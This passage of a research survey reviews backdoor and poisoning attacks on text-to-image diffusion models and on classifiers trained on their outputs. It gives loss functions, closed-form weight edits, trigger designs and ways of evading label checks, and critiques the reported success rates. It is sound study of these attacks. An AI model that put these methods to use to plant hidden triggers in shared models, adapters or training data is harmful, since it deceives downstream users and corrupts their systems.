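Here w is an ordinary prompt, and β sets how much weight the backdoor gets. The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when two vectors point in the same direction. If y describes the singer Rick Astley, the denoising network receives "A boat on a lake" with a Cyrillic "o" as a request for Rick Astley and draws him, even though the network itself is unmodified. In a milder version of the attack, the teacher receives the user's prompt with one word changed to an attribute such as "black and white", so only the look of the scene changes.

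Training needs text but no images, and planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor. Struppek and colleagues measured how closely the images matched the attacker's description. They did not report an attack success rate because they thought a single rate described such varied outputs poorly. With some prompts, parts of the original scene remained until the team replaced more than one letter, and adding attributes sometimes did not change the appearance of celebrities.

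Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, rightly object that a simple check of character codes will catch a look-alike letter. Struppek and colleagues suggest the same check, but it does not help against emojis, acronyms or ordinary words, which their method can also use as triggers.

### Poisoned pairs of images and captions

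Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without changing the text encoder. Their attack, BadT2I, can put a small picture in the corner of the image, swap one object for another or add a style such as watercolour. In the main tests, the trigger was a zero-width space, an invisible character that the encoder still processes.

To plant the stamp, the team pasted it onto training images and put the trigger in their captions. The loss was

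λ · ‖ε_θ(z′_t, t, c′) − ε‖² + (1 − λ) · ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖²

where z′_t is the noisy latent of a stamped image, c′ is its encoded caption with the trigger, and z_t and c belong to an ordinary image and caption. The symbol ε̂ stands for the noise estimate of a frozen copy of the original network. The left half of the formula is normal diffusion training on poisoned pairs, and the right half holds the network to its old behaviour on everything else.

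Swapping objects did not require altered pictures. To turn dogs into cats, the team gave a frozen network and a trainable one the same noisy picture of a cat. The frozen network received the true caption, while the trainable network received a caption with the trigger added and "dog" in place of "cat", and was trained to match the frozen network's noise estimate. The team used 500 captioned pictures, half of dogs and half of cats. The backdoored model also turned a "puppy" into a kitten, although no training caption contained "puppy", so it had learned something about meaning and not just how to substitute words.

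| Target | Training steps | Attack success rate | FID (clean model: 12.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped picture | 2,000 | 88.5–98.8% | 13.00–13.44 |
| Swapped object | 8,000 | 65.8–73.0% | 12.75–12.95 |
| Added style | 8,000 | 60.1–75.7% | 13.16–13.25 |

The success rate is the share of images from triggered prompts that a classifier trained for the purpose recognised as altered. The shortest run took less than two hours on four high-end processors. Results for the semantic targets kept improving for several thousand steps after those for the stamp had levelled off, so network capacity was evidently not what limited the semantic changes.

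The attack as described needs the frozen copy and the altered loss, so an outsider who only supplies data could not carry it out, despite the term "data poisoning" in the paper's title. Zhai and colleagues also tried plain poisoning, with stamped images and the normal loss. It worked, but the stamp was less accurate and ordinary images were worse.

When the team used an ordinary phrase, "I love diffusion", as the trigger, prompts that contained only some of its words also produced the stamp. To fix this, they added training prompts with parts of the phrase, or with the whole phrase in the wrong place, and trained the network to respond to them normally. Later attacks that use everyday words as triggers rely on the same kind of counterexample.

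### Editing weights without training

EvilEdit, a 2024 attack described in its paper's title as taking "one second", inserts a backdoor by editing the model's cross-attention layers, without any training. Each layer multiplies a word's embedding (the vector the text encoder produces for it) by two matrices. One product, the key, determines how strongly the word influences each region of the image. The other, the value, is the information the region receives from the word.

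If a is the trigger's embedding and b the target's, the attacker wants a new matrix W′ that does to a what the old matrix W did to b, and changes as little as possible otherwise. In its simplest form, this means minimising

‖W′a − Wb‖² + μ · ‖W′ − W‖²

where μ sets the penalty for changing the matrix. Because the layer only multiplies, ordinary algebra gives the answer directly:

W′ = W + W(b − a)aᵀ / (μ + ‖a‖²)

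When μ is small, W′a is almost equal to Wb, so the layer's output for the trigger is almost the same as its original output for the target. For any other word with embedding e, the output moves in the same direction by an amount proportional to a·e, the overlap between that word and the trigger. The output for a word with no overlap does not change, and the output for a word whose overlap is a tenth of ‖a‖² moves about a tenth as far as the trigger's. As in the statistical theory of poisoning described earlier, a backdoor is easy to plant and well hidden when its trigger lies in a direction that ordinary inputs rarely use.

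In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that the edit changes about 19 million of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 860 million denoising parameters and has a success rate of 98.3%. The method's weakness is that an encoder gives the same word somewhat different numbers in different sentences, so one set of numbers does not cover every use of the trigger.

Training-based attacks now also require less computing power. Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *STEDiff* that the usual fine-tuning updates more weights and covers more denoising steps than necessary. By leaving out the excess, they planted backdoors up to 15 times faster with 82% less graphics memory. Computing power is no longer much of a barrier to an attacker who has the weights.

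### A few photographs and a new word

In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) attacked generators through the personalisation methods that teach them new objects, using photographs that don't match the words. An honest user pairs pictures of one particular dog with "[V] dog", where [V] is an invented word, but the attacker pairs them with "[V] car".

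The outcome depends on the personalisation method. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the encoder's dictionary and learns an embedding for it, leaving the denoising network unchanged, so the backdoor has no effect on prompts without that entry. DreamBooth keeps the existing dictionary and retrains the denoising network, which must learn to generate the dog for "[V] car" while still generating cars for "car".

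Huang and colleagues used four to six photographs per target and generated 100 images for each combination of trigger and target. They used a separate model, CLIP, to classify each image as closer to the object named in the prompt or to the target. The target appeared in 99% to 100% of images with Textual Inversion and in 44% to 100% with DreamBooth.

DreamBooth also badly degraded the images produced from ordinary prompts. For backpack prompts without a trigger, CLIP recognised a backpack in 98% of images from the clean model, 99% from the Textual Inversion models, and only 9% from the DreamBooth models. Anyone who tried a few ordinary prompts would have rejected the DreamBooth models, so they hardly count as having a hidden backdoor.

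Huang and colleagues' experiment on the number of target images does not support their claim that an attacker may need only one photograph. They trained on six images each time, varying how many showed the target dog and using ordinary cars for the rest. With Textual Inversion and the trigger "[V] car", the attack succeeded 1% of the time with one dog picture, 75% with three and 98% with five. This measures the effect of contradictory examples, and an attacker with a single photograph could leave out the cars.

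The trigger can also look natural. The team registered "beautiful car" as a single dictionary entry, so "beautiful" and "car" kept their normal meanings when used separately. They argue that a victim would struggle to find one new entry among tens of thousands, but comparing the dictionary with the public original would reveal it at once. The comparison wouldn't show whether the entry is malicious, because every legitimate use of Textual Inversion also adds one.

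### A backdoor in the adapter

Apart from Textual Inversion's new dictionary entries, all the attacks so far require the victim to download a whole modified model. Lyu and colleagues put their backdoor, MasqLoRA, in a LoRA adapter. A LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 768 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 8 wide, the correction has 12,288 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. LoRA files are therefore small, which is why people share so many of them. The user combines the adapter with a trustworthy base model, so checking the base model won't reveal the backdoor.

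Lyu and colleagues give the example of an adapter that draws a certain kind of car when the prompt is "a photo of a car", but a cat when it is "a photo of a cool car". Training an adapter directly on such pairs failed, with success rates of 5.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL, a larger successor. They attribute this to how close the two phrases are in meaning. A small correction can change the model's behaviour smoothly over a wide area of meaning, but it cannot easily make "car" and "cool car" produce entirely different things, and the clean and poisoned examples pull the weights in opposite directions.

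Their solution is to move the trigger away from its neighbour inside the text encoder, before the denoising network has to deal with it. They add a loss

(1 − s_p)² + (1 + s_n)²

where s_p is the cosine similarity between the trigger's embedding and that of "cat", and s_n is its similarity to "car". The loss falls as the trigger approaches "cat" and as it turns away from "car". They also give poisoned examples more weight at the noisiest steps, where the network settles the overall shape of the picture. The success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, with the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. These are averages over cats, dogs and planes as targets, with 5,000 triggered images for each.

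So poisoning an adapter takes a deliberate method, at least when the trigger resembles an innocent phrase. Success rates were also lower for adapters that imitate an art style. With disturbing imagery as the target, they ranged from 75.1% to 88.1% across six styles and six kinds of content.

### Triggers in ordinary language

Triggers made of invisible characters or invented words are easy to filter and unlikely to occur in a benign prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT for words that naturally go together, and used pairs such as "a banana and a hand" or "a mouse and a cat". The second word acts as the trigger only when it appears with the first. The targets were a plain yellow image, a chessboard and detailed pictures made with ChatGPT.

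The generator's existing associations with cats make the attack difficult. To weaken them, the team altered each target image slightly, so that it looked the same to a person but scored as a good match for the triggered prompt on CLIP's similarity scale. Real image-caption pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.34 on this scale. The targets scored at most 0.26 before the alteration and at least 0.67 after it. The team then fine-tuned the generator on these images and on normal pictures for the prompt without the trigger. They report success rates above 90% with only ten poisoned samples.

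That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. An image counted as a success if it was more similar to the target than to a clean model's picture for the untriggered prompt, so it did not have to be a close copy of the target. Each rate is based on ten generated images, and nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. The team also did the fine-tuning itself, so the experiment did not test slipping ten images into another person's training set.

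Other attacks use a sentence's structure or meaning as the trigger. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that triggered prompts tend to cause abnormal behavior that a defender can detect, and uses sentence structure instead of a fixed word. SemBD, the attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), responds to a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user words it.

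SemBD edits the same key and value matrices as EvilEdit, but uses a short training run on 11 paraphrases of the trigger scene. Training makes the edited matrices respond to each paraphrase with the output that the original matrices give for the attacker's target description. A second loss preserves the original outputs for fragments of the scene, so that "a cat in the garden" does not activate the backdoor. On 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5, the attack's success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 100%.

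A backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning can also activate when the prompt contains only part of that meaning. Without the second loss, 78% of incomplete prompts activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% did so on SDXL. With the second loss, the overall rates fell to 3% and 6%, but on SDXL, 38% of prompts that left out the subject and 30% of those that left out the location still activated the backdoor. The attack also changed ordinary images more than EvilEdit did, scoring 0.33 against 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference between two images.

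### Poisoned pairs that look correct

All these attacks require either control of the model or training pairs that a person would reject, such as a dog captioned "car". *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) presents the first clean-label attack on text-to-image generators, in which every poisoned image still matches its caption. The images contain almost invisible noise, and each caption combines a synonym with an unusual sentence structure.

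According to an online summary of the paper, the attacker adjusts a harmless picture so that its latent moves towards that of the forbidden target, while a person sees hardly any change. This can work because a latent diffusion model trains on latents. The attacker might reword the caption "a happy woman is talking on cell phone" as "when talking on cell phone, the female is very happy". Only the synonym and the sentence structure together should activate the backdoor, so the attacker adds normal pictures whose captions have one without the other. These extra examples reduced the share of prompts with half the trigger that activated the backdoor from more than 80% to below 5%.

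The summary reports an average success rate of 97.2% over three targets, with 50 poisoned images in the fine-tuning data for Stable Diffusion 1.5. These numbers are provisional because the summary gives both 99.4% and 97.2% for the same target. The count of 50 also understates what the attack requires. The attacker must place 300 of the extra examples too, for a total of 350 files in a set of 3,650, or nearly one in ten. An attacker could plausibly reach that share if the victim is a hobbyist who collects a few thousand pictures from one source, but it would be very hard in a dataset of billions. Still, unlike in the other prompt-triggered attacks, the attacker never touches the victim's model or training program.

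### How well the success rates agree

Two of the 2026 studies reran older attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to compare them with their own.

| Attack | Success rate in tests by Chen, Jiang and colleagues | Success rate in tests by Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SemBD | 100% | not tested |
| MasqLoRA | not tested | 99.8% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 98.3% |
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 97.6% | not tested |
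| VillanDiffusion | 90.8% | not tested |
| Personalisation | 74.5% | 82.5% |
| Sentence structure | 66.2% | not tested |
| BadT2I | 53.6% | 75.2% |

The teams report similar results for EvilEdit, but their results for BadT2I differ by more than 20 points. Zhai and colleagues reported between 65.8% and 73.0% for BadT2I when swapping objects. In both reruns, personalisation scored far below the 99% or more that Huang and colleagues measured with Textual Inversion. Different targets, triggers and judges could produce such gaps. Each team's method came first in its own table, although Chen, Jiang and colleagues' method tied with EvilEdit. Several methods work nearly every time on this model, but their ranking is much less certain.

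### Who would type the trigger

In all these tests, the researchers typed the trigger themselves. Outside the laboratory, the choice of trigger largely determines who could do so.

A user who writes in English is unlikely to type a zero-width space or a Cyrillic "o" by accident. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a prompt-improvement tool that secretly inserts the character, or post prompts containing it online for others to copy. Both are plausible, since such tools and collections exist, but the attacker would have to distribute the tool or the prompts as well as the model. A user who writes in Russian would type the Cyrillic letter constantly and might expose the backdoor within minutes.

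An attacker who uses an everyday phrase as the trigger doesn't also have to trick people into typing it. Lyu and colleagues note that popular adapters on Civitai reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads, and the trigger for their style adapters was "high-quality", a phrase people often add to prompts. A backdoor with such a common trigger will almost certainly activate, but so often that it is almost impossible to hide. Suppose that users of an adapter make a million images and that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. At a success rate of 99%, the target appears 99 times. If it is a cat where a car should be, those users will try again or complain on the adapter's page. If one prompt in ten contained the trigger, the target would appear 99,000 times, and moderators would probably remove the file long before that. None of these teams counted how often their triggers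 occur in real prompts, though collections of such prompts are public.

The double trigger in the clean-label attack is so rare that the attacker would probably have to type it themselves. The attack therefore suits someone who wants to get forbidden pictures from a hosted service or embarrass the company that runs it much better than someone who wants to reach other users.

The experiments also end once a classifier, CLIP or a language model confirms that the target is in the image, so they don't test what happens when the image is used. Chen, Jiang and colleagues justify their attack partly by the danger that people will reuse generated images as data, but they trained no other model on the output. Lyu and colleagues list advertising and political propaganda among the attacker's aims. Both depend on how people react to the images, which the experiments didn't measure.

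### Beyond Stable Diffusion 1.x

Much of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Researchers use them because they are small and open, and because a new attack is easiest to compare with old ones on the same model. SDXL, released a year later, is about four times as large and has two text encoders.

The attacks carried over to SDXL with little loss. MasqLoRA calculated its similarity scores in each of SDXL's two encoders and averaged them. SemBD averaged 99.6% over five pairs of scenes and targets on SDXL, compared with 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though its trigger was less precise on SDXL.

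Dai and colleagues also attacked FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model whose denoising network is a transformer. Their method carries over to a different design because it uses only CLIP to prepare the poisoned images and then fine-tunes the generator in the normal way. EvilEdit and SemBD are tied more closely to the older design because they edit matrices that handle only the text, in layers set aside for that purpose. FLUX.1 processes text and image together, so an attacker would have to work out again which weights to edit.

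An autoregressive generator, which produces a picture piece by piece as a language model writes a sentence, differs even more from the models tested. It does not estimate noise, so the losses used in BadT2I and MasqLoRA do not apply to it directly. Training on poisoned pairs of captions and images could in principle work on any generator that learns from such pairs, but none of the experiments described here tried it on an autoregressive one, so their success rates are not evidence about that family.

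### Several backdoors and further training

Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 backdoors in one text encoder, each triggered by a different character. The backdoors' measured strength declined as their number grew, but the images still matched their targets, and the encoder's accuracy on a standard recognition test fell only slightly. They then used the encoder with all 32 backdoors in an image-search program without any adjustment. When they changed one character in the same query each time, the program returned pictures close to the 32 different targets.

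Combining adapters causes more interference. Lyu and colleagues loaded up to four poisoned adapters at once, as hobbyists do with clean ones. The success rate fell from 99.8% with one adapter to 91.6% with four for adapters that draw objects, and from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles. Ordinary images also matched their prompts less closely. The team did not test four clean adapters for comparison, so part of that decline may come from stacking adapters, whether or not they are poisoned.

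Many people train a downloaded model further on their own pictures, and in two studies backdoors survived further training. Zhai and colleagues trained a model with the stamp backdoor for another 10,000 steps on ordinary data, more than twice as many as they had used to plant it. The stamp still appeared, with an average squared error of 0.068. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that SemBD's success rate stayed above 90% through further training, whether they updated the whole model or only a LoRA.

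The algebra of matrix editing suggests that ordinary training does not repair the backdoor because it barely changes the matrix's output for the trigger. Training on a word with embedding e changes a matrix W by an amount of the form g·eᵀ, where g depends on the network's error. This changes the output for a trigger with embedding a by g·(e·a), which is close to zero if the trigger has little in common with the words in the new captions.

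Struppek and colleagues expected their backdoors to last because most applications use a text encoder unmodified. That assumption is less safe now, since Lyu and colleagues say that people who share adapters commonly train the encoder along with the denoising network.

Further training does work against a backdoor when the captions include the trigger. Zhai and colleagues added their trigger to the start of some captions of normal images, the same position as in the attack, and the backdoor quickly disappeared. When they put the trigger at random positions, the backdoor weakened more slowly. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can rarely do this on purpose, but it might happen by chance if the trigger is an everyday phrase. For example, a user who trains on ordinary photographs of cars captioned "cool car" would be teaching the model to associate that phrase with cars. Lyu and colleagues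 report no test of whether MasqLoRA would survive such training.

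## End-to-end experiments with classifiers trained on generated images

Several teams have tested whether the mark a backdoored generator draws in its images also creates a backdoor in a classifier trained on them. They generate a training set, train a classifier on it and test the classifier on images that carry the mark. The attack works only if the generator learns to draw the mark in images of one class and the classifier learns to associate the mark with that class.

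### Passing a mark through the generator

Lu and colleagues divide their Data-Chain Backdoor, which the traffic-sign example was based on, into three stages. In the registry stage, the attacker trains the generator on marked pictures of one class. In the manifestation stage, the victim's ordinary requests for that class return pictures with the mark. In the transfer stage, the victim's classifier learns the mark.

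For the main test, the team trained a generator from scratch on CIFAR-10 and mixed its output with an equal number of real photographs. Marked pictures made up 5% of the mixture if the attacker had marked every training picture of the target class, and 2.5% if the attacker had marked half of them. For comparison, the team put each pattern directly on the same share of real photographs, with no generator involved.

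| Pattern | Direct, 5% marked | Through generator, 5% | Direct, 2.5% marked | Through generator, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (regular stripes) | 96.80% | 99.61% | 91.43% | 76.30% |
| LC (a mark on pictures made harder to recognise) | 67.27% | 72.19% | 36.18% | 14.13% |
| Narcissus (fine, optimised pattern) | 98.79% | 63.29% | 97.88% | 58.61% |
| COMBAT (fine pattern, different for each picture) | 97.72% | 75.03% | 93.28% | 63.51% |

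The figures are attack success rates on marked test photographs. In every row, halving the share of marked pictures reduced the success rate more when the mark had to pass through the generator. Lu and colleagues explain that a generator reproduces the mark less consistently when it is trained on both marked and unmarked pictures of the same class. An attacker who owns the training data can avoid this by marking every picture in the class.

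The victim still gets most of the benefit of the extra data. Classifiers trained partly on images from the fully marked generators had a clean accuracy of 94.2% to 94.4%, compared with 94.5% for one that used a clean generator. However, one measure of image quality, the Inception Score, rose from 10.03 to 16.01 with the stripes. This score is higher when a recognition network labels the images confidently and the images cover many labels. The paper describes the scores as close to those of the clean generator, but this is true only of FID. A victim would need the clean generator's Inception Score to notice the change, and might mistake the increase for an improvement.

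### Why fine patterns fade

Lu and colleagues attribute the loss of fine patterns partly to compression. Stable Diffusion's compressor turns each block of 8 × 8 pixels, which is 192 numbers in colour, into four numbers. The SIG stripes repeat six times across the picture, so in a picture 256 pixels wide they are about 43 pixels, or more than five blocks, apart. Four numbers per block can easily describe stripes that wide. A pattern that changes from one pixel to the next is harder to preserve, because the same four numbers must also describe everything a viewer would notice.

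Compression can't explain the Narcissus result on CIFAR-10, however, because that generator worked directly on pixels. The other cause they name is denoising. Suppose the network gets a picture right except that it leaves out a pattern δ. From the noising formula, its noise estimate is then wrong by √(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) · δ, which adds to the training loss

ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖δ‖²

The multiplier is 1/3 at the step where ᾱ_t is 0.25 and 99 where it is 0.99. Training therefore does little to teach the network a faint pattern until the last, almost noiseless steps. While the picture is still uncertain, the network also minimizes its error by predicting an average of the possible pictures, which blurs any detail that differs from one picture to the next, as COMBAT's pattern does.

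The formula also shows that the penalty for leaving a pattern out grows with the square of its strength. In these tests, SIG changed pixel values by up to 40 levels out of 255, Narcissus by up to 16 and COMBAT by up to 10. Lu's team attributes the success of SIG's stripes to their simplicity, but the stripes were also much stronger than the other two patterns, and the experiments did not compare simple and fine patterns of equal strength.

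Even the stripes were somewhat less effective with a latent diffusion model trained from scratch on larger pictures. On ImageNet-10, which contains ten classes of photographs, their success rate fell from 75.6% with direct marking to 66.8% through the generator. The rate for U-COMBAT, a version of COMBAT designed to survive compression, fell from 74.5% to 51.6%.

Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper but brings a further difficulty, since Stable Diffusion already has firm habits about what a golf ball looks like. Plain fine-tuning with the COMBAT pattern on golf balls gave the 2.5% success rate mentioned earlier. The pattern also leaked into other classes, and a classifier that sees a mark in every class has no reason to connect it with one of them. The team made three changes:

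- They trained the pattern to fool a classifier even after blurring, and averaged it over many pictures so that the generator had only one pattern to learn.
- They added a loss that keeps the other classes normal.
- They penalised the generator if it treated marked and unmarked golf balls too similarly, both early and late in denoising.

| Version | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.5% | 79.21 |
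| All changes except the tougher pattern | 26.4% | 25.55 |
| All changes except protection of other classes | 0.2% | 73.53 |
| All changes except the penalty for similarity | 38.7% | 24.88 |
| All three changes | 46.5% | 24.84 |

Protecting the other classes was evidently necessary. The stripes reached 63.7% with the improved method, close to the 66.8% they reached with the generator trained from scratch.

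The 46.5% may not be due entirely to the backdoor. In the fine-tuning tests, Lu and colleagues put a stronger pattern on the test photographs than on the training pictures. They call it slightly stronger, but for COMBAT the strength was 25 levels rather than 10. COMBAT patterns are optimised to mislead classifiers, so at that strength the pattern might sometimes fool even a clean classifier, and the results don't include a test of this. The classifier in the 0.2% row can't serve as a control because it had seen the pattern in several classes and could have learned to ignore it.

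The attack also worked against victims with few photographs of their own, who have the most reason to use a generator. In one test, the team used synthetic pictures to train only a simple final layer on CLIP's image features. The attack's success rate was up to 60.3% with the stripes and 64.5% with U-COMBAT. In another test, the team trained a classifier on five real photographs and 800 generated ones per class. The generated pictures raised clean accuracy by more than ten points but also planted the backdoor in the classifier.

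### Misspelled words as triggers

*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) introduced Eidolon, an attack that marks only the pictures whose prompts contain a certain word, whereas Data-Chain marks every picture of a class. The attacker picks a word that the victim might type without being tricked. It can be a common misspelling of the target class, such as "ct" for "cat", which the team obtained by asking ChatGPT for plausible typing errors. It can also be a word that often appears in captions of the target class and rarely elsewhere.

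The attacker alters two parts of Stable Diffusion, training the denoising network to draw a small patch in response to an invented word, and the text encoder to treat a prompt for a "cat" as a request for that patch together with, for example, a dog. The victim asked for a cat, so they label the resulting picture of a dog with a patch "cat". The classifier later learns to associate the patch with the label "cat".

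Unlike the pictures in Data-Chain, these don't match their labels, and a person would notice. The patch covers about 6% or 11% of the picture. To get past automatic checks, the attacker optimises the patch before training the generator, until CLIP classifies a dog with the patch as a cat. Each round of optimisation runs the patch through Stable Diffusion's compressor so that the optimised details survive compression. Al Nahian and colleagues then used BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether 180 marked pictures contained the class on their label. BLIP accepted 97.22% of them, compared with 0.60% when the optimisation left out the compressor and 0.50% when the patch was not optimised.

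A classifier trained on the pictures that BLIP accepted had an attack success rate of 99.76% with the full method, 3.50% without the compressor and 3.36% with the plain patch. The two low rates are weak evidence about whether a plain patch can pass from a generator to a classifier, because BLIP had removed nearly all the marked pictures before training. Getting past BLIP also depends on which model the attacker optimises against. With a smaller version of CLIP, BLIP accepted only 34.80% of the pictures.

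*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* proposes four tests that it calls necessary for a backdoor to spread from an image generator to classifiers trained on its images. According to Papernotes' summary, ordinary prompts must still produce good training images, the trigger must reliably produce the mark under the target label, marked images must pass an automatic label check, and a normally trained classifier must pick up the backdoor. The second test is not always necessary, since Data-Chain spreads without any trigger in the prompt.

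Al Nahian and colleagues tested twelve classifier designs, seven on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, and five on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Real labelled images were scarce, with only 4,000 for each CIFAR dataset. When the trigger was a characteristic word, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 97.16% to 99.63% across designs. Papernotes gives averages of 96.09% on CIFAR-100 and 94.36% on TinyImageNet.

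These rates cover only the nine classes the attacker used as victims. Over all the classes in CIFAR-100, the rate for one classifier design fell from 94.67% to 69.85%, and the rate for the most susceptible design fell from 98.22% to 91.23%. The patch still worked on most classes for which the generator had never produced a marked example. The paper's claim that one generator can infect a virtually unlimited number of classifiers extrapolates from twelve designs, but it's reasonable with regard to the attacker's effort, which doesn't increase with each new classifier.

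According to Papernotes, a secondary source, older generator backdoors hardly transfer to classifiers trained on the generated images. On CIFAR-10, it lists success rates of 0% to 12.89% for the three versions of BadT2I, 0% for the attack in *Rickrolling the Artist* and 3.01% for one other method. Such low rates are plausible, at least for backdoors that replace one object with another or add a style, because they give the classifier no distinctive mark to learn. A stamp in the corner provides such a mark, and the stamp version of BadT2I has the highest of these rates.

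### How many marked pictures an attacker needs

Eidolon's published results show that with a trigger probability of only 0.005, half of all marked photographs fooled the classifier. Al Nahian and colleagues describe this as the probability that a trigger appears in generation prompts, but they don't specify whether they count all prompts or only those for the target class. They generated 10,000 pictures for ten classes, so if the classes were equal in size, the two readings differ by a factor of ten.

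| Trigger probability | Marked pictures, if over all prompts | Marked pictures, if over target-class prompts | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50 | 5 | 50.26% | 83.06% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 83.53% | 83.25% |
| 0.02 | 200 | 20 | 94.21% | 83.00% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 50 | 99.66% | 82.85% |

The 0.05 figure seems more likely to be a share of the whole dataset, because the paper elsewhere calls it the "poison ratio", a term that usually has that meaning. On either reading, clean accuracy barely changes with the share of marked images, so a victim could not use it to tell how many were in the dataset.

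The choice of reading matters because the attack depends on natural typing errors. The paper cites a rate of 2.45 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words. If a victim misspells "cat" 3% of the time and one prompt in ten is for a cat, then 0.3% of all prompts contain a misspelled "cat", and fewer contain the particular misspelling the attacker chose. If the doses in the table are shares of all prompts (the wider reading), 0.3% is below the lowest dose. If they are shares of cat prompts (the narrower reading), 3% lies between the two highest doses, where the attack almost always works.

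Either way, the calculation assumes that somebody types each prompt by hand. A person who wants 10,000 training pictures will more likely write a short program that inserts ten class names into one sentence. Such a program makes no random typos, so the trigger "ct" would appear in either every cat prompt or none. In the experiments, the team inserted the triggers at regular intervals. The attack was about as effective when the trigger was a characteristic word instead of a misspelling. Such words are a better fit for victims who have a language model write varied captions.

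### Traffic signs and ordinary noise

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) poisons a training set using a backdoor with a trigger in the generator's starting noise. Such backdoors seemed unsuited to this because the victim's program draws the noise itself, so the attack uses a trigger that ordinary noise sometimes resembles by chance. For a generator of German traffic signs, a 4 × 4 pixel trigger activated the backdoor in about 15% of pictures made from ordinary noise, and an 8 × 8 pixel trigger did so in about 1%. These accidental activations, which would have been a defect in earlier attacks, put the marked pictures into the training set.

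In training, the attacker adds the trigger to the noisy pictures only during part of the denoising process, for example between steps 750 and 250 out of 1,000. Adding it at the beginning or in the middle worked, but adding it only in the last 500 steps mostly failed, probably because the picture's content is settled by then. The attacker also trains the model to ignore the trigger when the victim asks for any class except the chosen one.

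The team tested three arrangements. In the first, a request for one class sometimes returned a picture of one other class with a magenta square. In the second, it returned a correct picture with the square, which makes the attack clean-label. In the third, it returned a picture of any class with the square. They then trained a ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, only on generated pictures. The datasets were CIFAR-10, GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs, and CALISA, a new collection of 40 types of Canadian and US signs. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate with the original sampler and then with DDIM, a faster one.

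| Dataset | No backdoor | One other class | Correct pictures | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6% / 11.0% | 90.6% / 69.7% | 96.5% / 49.2% | 95.0% / 69.4% |
| GTSRB | 3.9% / 2.7% | 80.3% / 98.5% | 28.4% / 17.6% | 98.5% / 79.0% |
| CALISA | 2.5% / 0.7% | 100% / 53.8% | 64.4% / 28.6% | 86.9% / 96.5% |

The column for classifiers without a backdoor is a control, and it shows that the magenta square alone rarely causes misclassification. The 11% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 10% of test pictures in each class, which suggests that the count includes pictures already in the target class.

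The attacker couldn't precisely control the share of marked pictures in the chosen class. With the same trigger size, it ranged from 2.7% to 28.5%, depending on the dataset, the arrangement and the sampler. This share also didn't predict the attack's success rate well. On CALISA with the original sampler, 2.7% of the pictures in that class were marked, or about 27 out of 1,000, and the success rate was 100%. With DDIM, the share was higher, at 3.9%, but the success rate was 53.8%. Differences between samplers or chance variation between training runs could explain this, and the table has only one figure per setting.

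Aiken and colleagues wanted the classifier to confuse only one pair of classes, but in their first arrangement it also misread marked pictures of other classes. They conclude that the method is not yet suitable for targeting a single pair. This failure is minor for an attacker who wants stop signs misread and doesn't care about the other classes.

Classifiers lost little clean accuracy. The paper's text gives the loss on CIFAR-10 as about 12%, but the table it refers to shows losses of 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points. On the two sign datasets, the loss was at most about two points. The magenta square is more noticeable, filling one-sixteenth of a 32 × 32 image. The team chose it because a program can count it easily, and did not test whether a subtle mark would transfer as well from this generator.

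### An attacker inside the augmentation process

Xiang and colleagues consider an attacker who does not need to alter the generator's weights. The victim uses Stable Diffusion to produce four variants of each photograph in a small set, and the attacker interferes during generation. Someone who produces such variants as a service for clients could do this.

Their attack, InvLBA, encodes a photograph as a latent, adds noise and changes the result z to

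z′ = (1 + w) · z + b

where w and b are the same for every picture. The attacker chooses them in advance so that a stand-in classifier assigns the finished pictures to the target class. The generator then completes the remaining denoising steps, which blend the change into the picture. Because the attacker makes the change in the latent, the compressor's encoder has no chance to discard it.

The attacker marked 20% of the images in the target class. Across six datasets, the attack's average success rate was 71.74%, ranging from 39.91% on a set of 196 car models to 98.27% on a reduced CIFAR-10. The attack also worked when the classifier's design differed from the stand-in's, with success rates between 50.00% and 98.19% for three other designs on three datasets.

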